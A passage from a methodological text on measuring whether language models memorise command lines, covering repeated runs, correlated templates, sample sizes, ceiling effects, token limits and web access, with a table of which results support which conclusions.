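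Running each item several times and averaging the results is a better solution. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons of models, variation between a model's answers to the same question usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. For HumanEval, which has 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models with scores near 50% have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

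Runs of the same item resemble one another, so five runs of 100 pairs provide less information than 500 separate pairs. Suppose that 0.16 of the 0.2256 variance in the example comes from variation between runs of the same item. With five runs, the correct standard error is 3.1 points, but treating the runs as 500 separate pairs would understate it as 2.1. The evaluator should average the runs for each item, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averaged differences.

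Reporting pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, can hide most of the gap between original tasks and their variants. If a model solves each original 80% of the time and each variant 40% of the time, the gap is 40 points. With five independent attempts, the pass@5 scores are nearly 100% and 92%, and the gap shrinks to 8 points. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of tasks that an agent solves on every attempt. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times.

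### Items that share a template

The four originals made from one template are not fully independent either. A model that fails on a request to sort by the third column will probably fail on the template's other three requests. In the extreme case, all four would always give the same result, and the test would contain 25 independent pairs instead of 100. The standard error of the 12-point gap would then double to 9.5 points.

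A correlation of 0.3 between the differences within a template multiplies the variance by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9, which raises the standard error to about 6.5 points and widens the interval to between −1 and 25. Because this interval includes zero, there might be no gap, but an evaluator who ignored the templates would report a clear one.

Miller gives a formula that corrects for this. If *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between an original and its variant, the corrected standard error is

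SE = (1/*n*) √[ Σ (*d*<sub>i</sub> − *G*)(*d*<sub>j</sub> − *G*) ],

summed over every *i* and *j* from the same template, including *i* = *j*. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected error was three times the uncorrected one. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* uses a different method, drawing whole groups of related items at random 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time.

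Neither method is reliable with only a few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, corrected intervals were still too narrow in small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. With 25 templates, it would be safer to use such a model, or to write more templates and fill in each one fewer times.

### How many pairs

For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% level, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

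*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/δ²,

where *V* is the variance of each pair's result. For the familiar gap, *V* is 0.2256, so detecting a true gap of 12 points requires about 123 pairs. For the difference between two gaps, the variances add up to 0.45, and the test needs the following numbers of familiar pairs, with as many control pairs again:

| True difference between the gaps | Pairs needed, one run each | Pairs needed, five runs each |
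|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 90 | 40 |
| 10 points | 350 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,420 | 610 |

The right-hand column again assumes that 0.16 of each variance comes from variation between runs. All the figures assume independent pairs, so shared templates would raise them. With 100 pairs and one run, the smallest difference between gaps that the test could reliably detect is about 19 points, so it had little chance of detecting a difference of 5 points.

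Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of pairs needed. The same rule applies to repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

Adding items is a more efficient use of runs than repeating items. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 5,700 answers with one run per item and 12,200 with five runs per item. But good items take much longer to write than commands take to generate, so an evaluator with a fixed set of items should still repeat them.

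### Ceilings and floors

If a model solves every original and every variant, the gap is zero, and the usual formula also gives a standard error of zero. This understates the uncertainty, because 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. More importantly, the items may be too easy to reveal a weakness. For example, three InterCode-CTF challenges only required agents to run them, and Honarvar and colleagues suggest excluding these from evaluations of recent models.

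A ceiling also distorts the difference between gaps. A fall from 98% to 94% is only 4 points, and a fall from 80% to 56% is 24, yet both cut the odds of success by about the same factor. If the familiar commands start at 98% and the controls at 80%, the familiar gap will tend to look smaller even if reversal disrupts both equally. Near the floor, a model that solves 3% of the originals can fall by at most 3 points. Both sets in the worked example start at 80%, which avoids the problem.

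The evaluator can use a pilot to adjust the difficulty, but keeping only the items that the tested model solved in the pilot would exaggerate the gap, as in the study of Java bug repair. To prevent this, the evaluator can pilot the items on a different model or run the tested model again after selecting the items.

### Budgets, manuals and the web

Reversed and renamed items may require longer reasoning, so a tight token limit can widen the gap between originals and variants, as Evolve-CTF's token-limit failures illustrate. The limit should be several times what the longest originals need, and the evaluator should report separately how many failures reached it. If many did, the evaluator should repeat the whole test with a higher limit, because retrying only the failures would give the variants extra chances.

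Supplying a manual only for the variants would cause a different error. The longer prompts might lower the variants' scores, but the manual might also raise them by helping with options the model had forgotten. Since the renamed items need a manual, every item should have one of similar length, short enough for the evaluator to include in full.

Web access can create a gap that looks like memorisation because it raises scores mainly on the originals. Solutions to common requests are online, while the new variants have none. CAISI reports that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a site hosting many benchmarks. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software they needed. An evaluator can instead install everything beforehand and disconnect the machine.

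### From results to conclusions

In the table below, a clear difference is one whose 95% interval excludes zero after the correction for shared templates.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Originals succeed and new values fail, while both succeed on the controls | The model mostly reuses stored command lines. |
| New values succeed, but reversed rules lower success clearly more than on the controls, and the wrong answers follow the old rule | The model knows the usual rules and fills in details correctly, but habit often overrides the manual. |
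| Success falls by similar amounts on familiar and control commands, and the whole interval for the difference is below 10 points | The second part of the claim passes for this change. The model may still have recalled some of the originals. |
| The familiar gap is 12 points and the control gap 7, with an interval from −8 to 18 | Undecided. The test needs more pairs or more runs. |
| New combinations fail in both sets, though the single commands succeed | The model has trouble combining commands. This is a limit on its ability, not evidence of memorisation. |
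| Renamed commands fail, and the invented commands fail about as often in their original form | The model has trouble learning commands from a manual. Its success with the usual names may rest on legitimate knowledge. |
| Reversed items fail, and so do the comprehension checks | Undecided. The model may have misread or distrusted the manual. |
| Success falls clearly more on the controls than on the familiar commands | Undecided. The controls may be harder, or familiarity may help the model to take in a changed rule. |
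| Originals and variants both score close to 100% | The model is competent on these items. Whether it relies on memory is undecided until harder items are available. |
| Originals and variants both score close to zero | The model is not competent on these items. Whether it relies on memory is undecided. |
| Most of the additional failures on variants reach the token limit | Undecided until the evaluator repeats both forms with a higher limit. |
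| A gap appears with web access and disappears without it | The model looked up answers during the test. The gap is not evidence of memorisation. |
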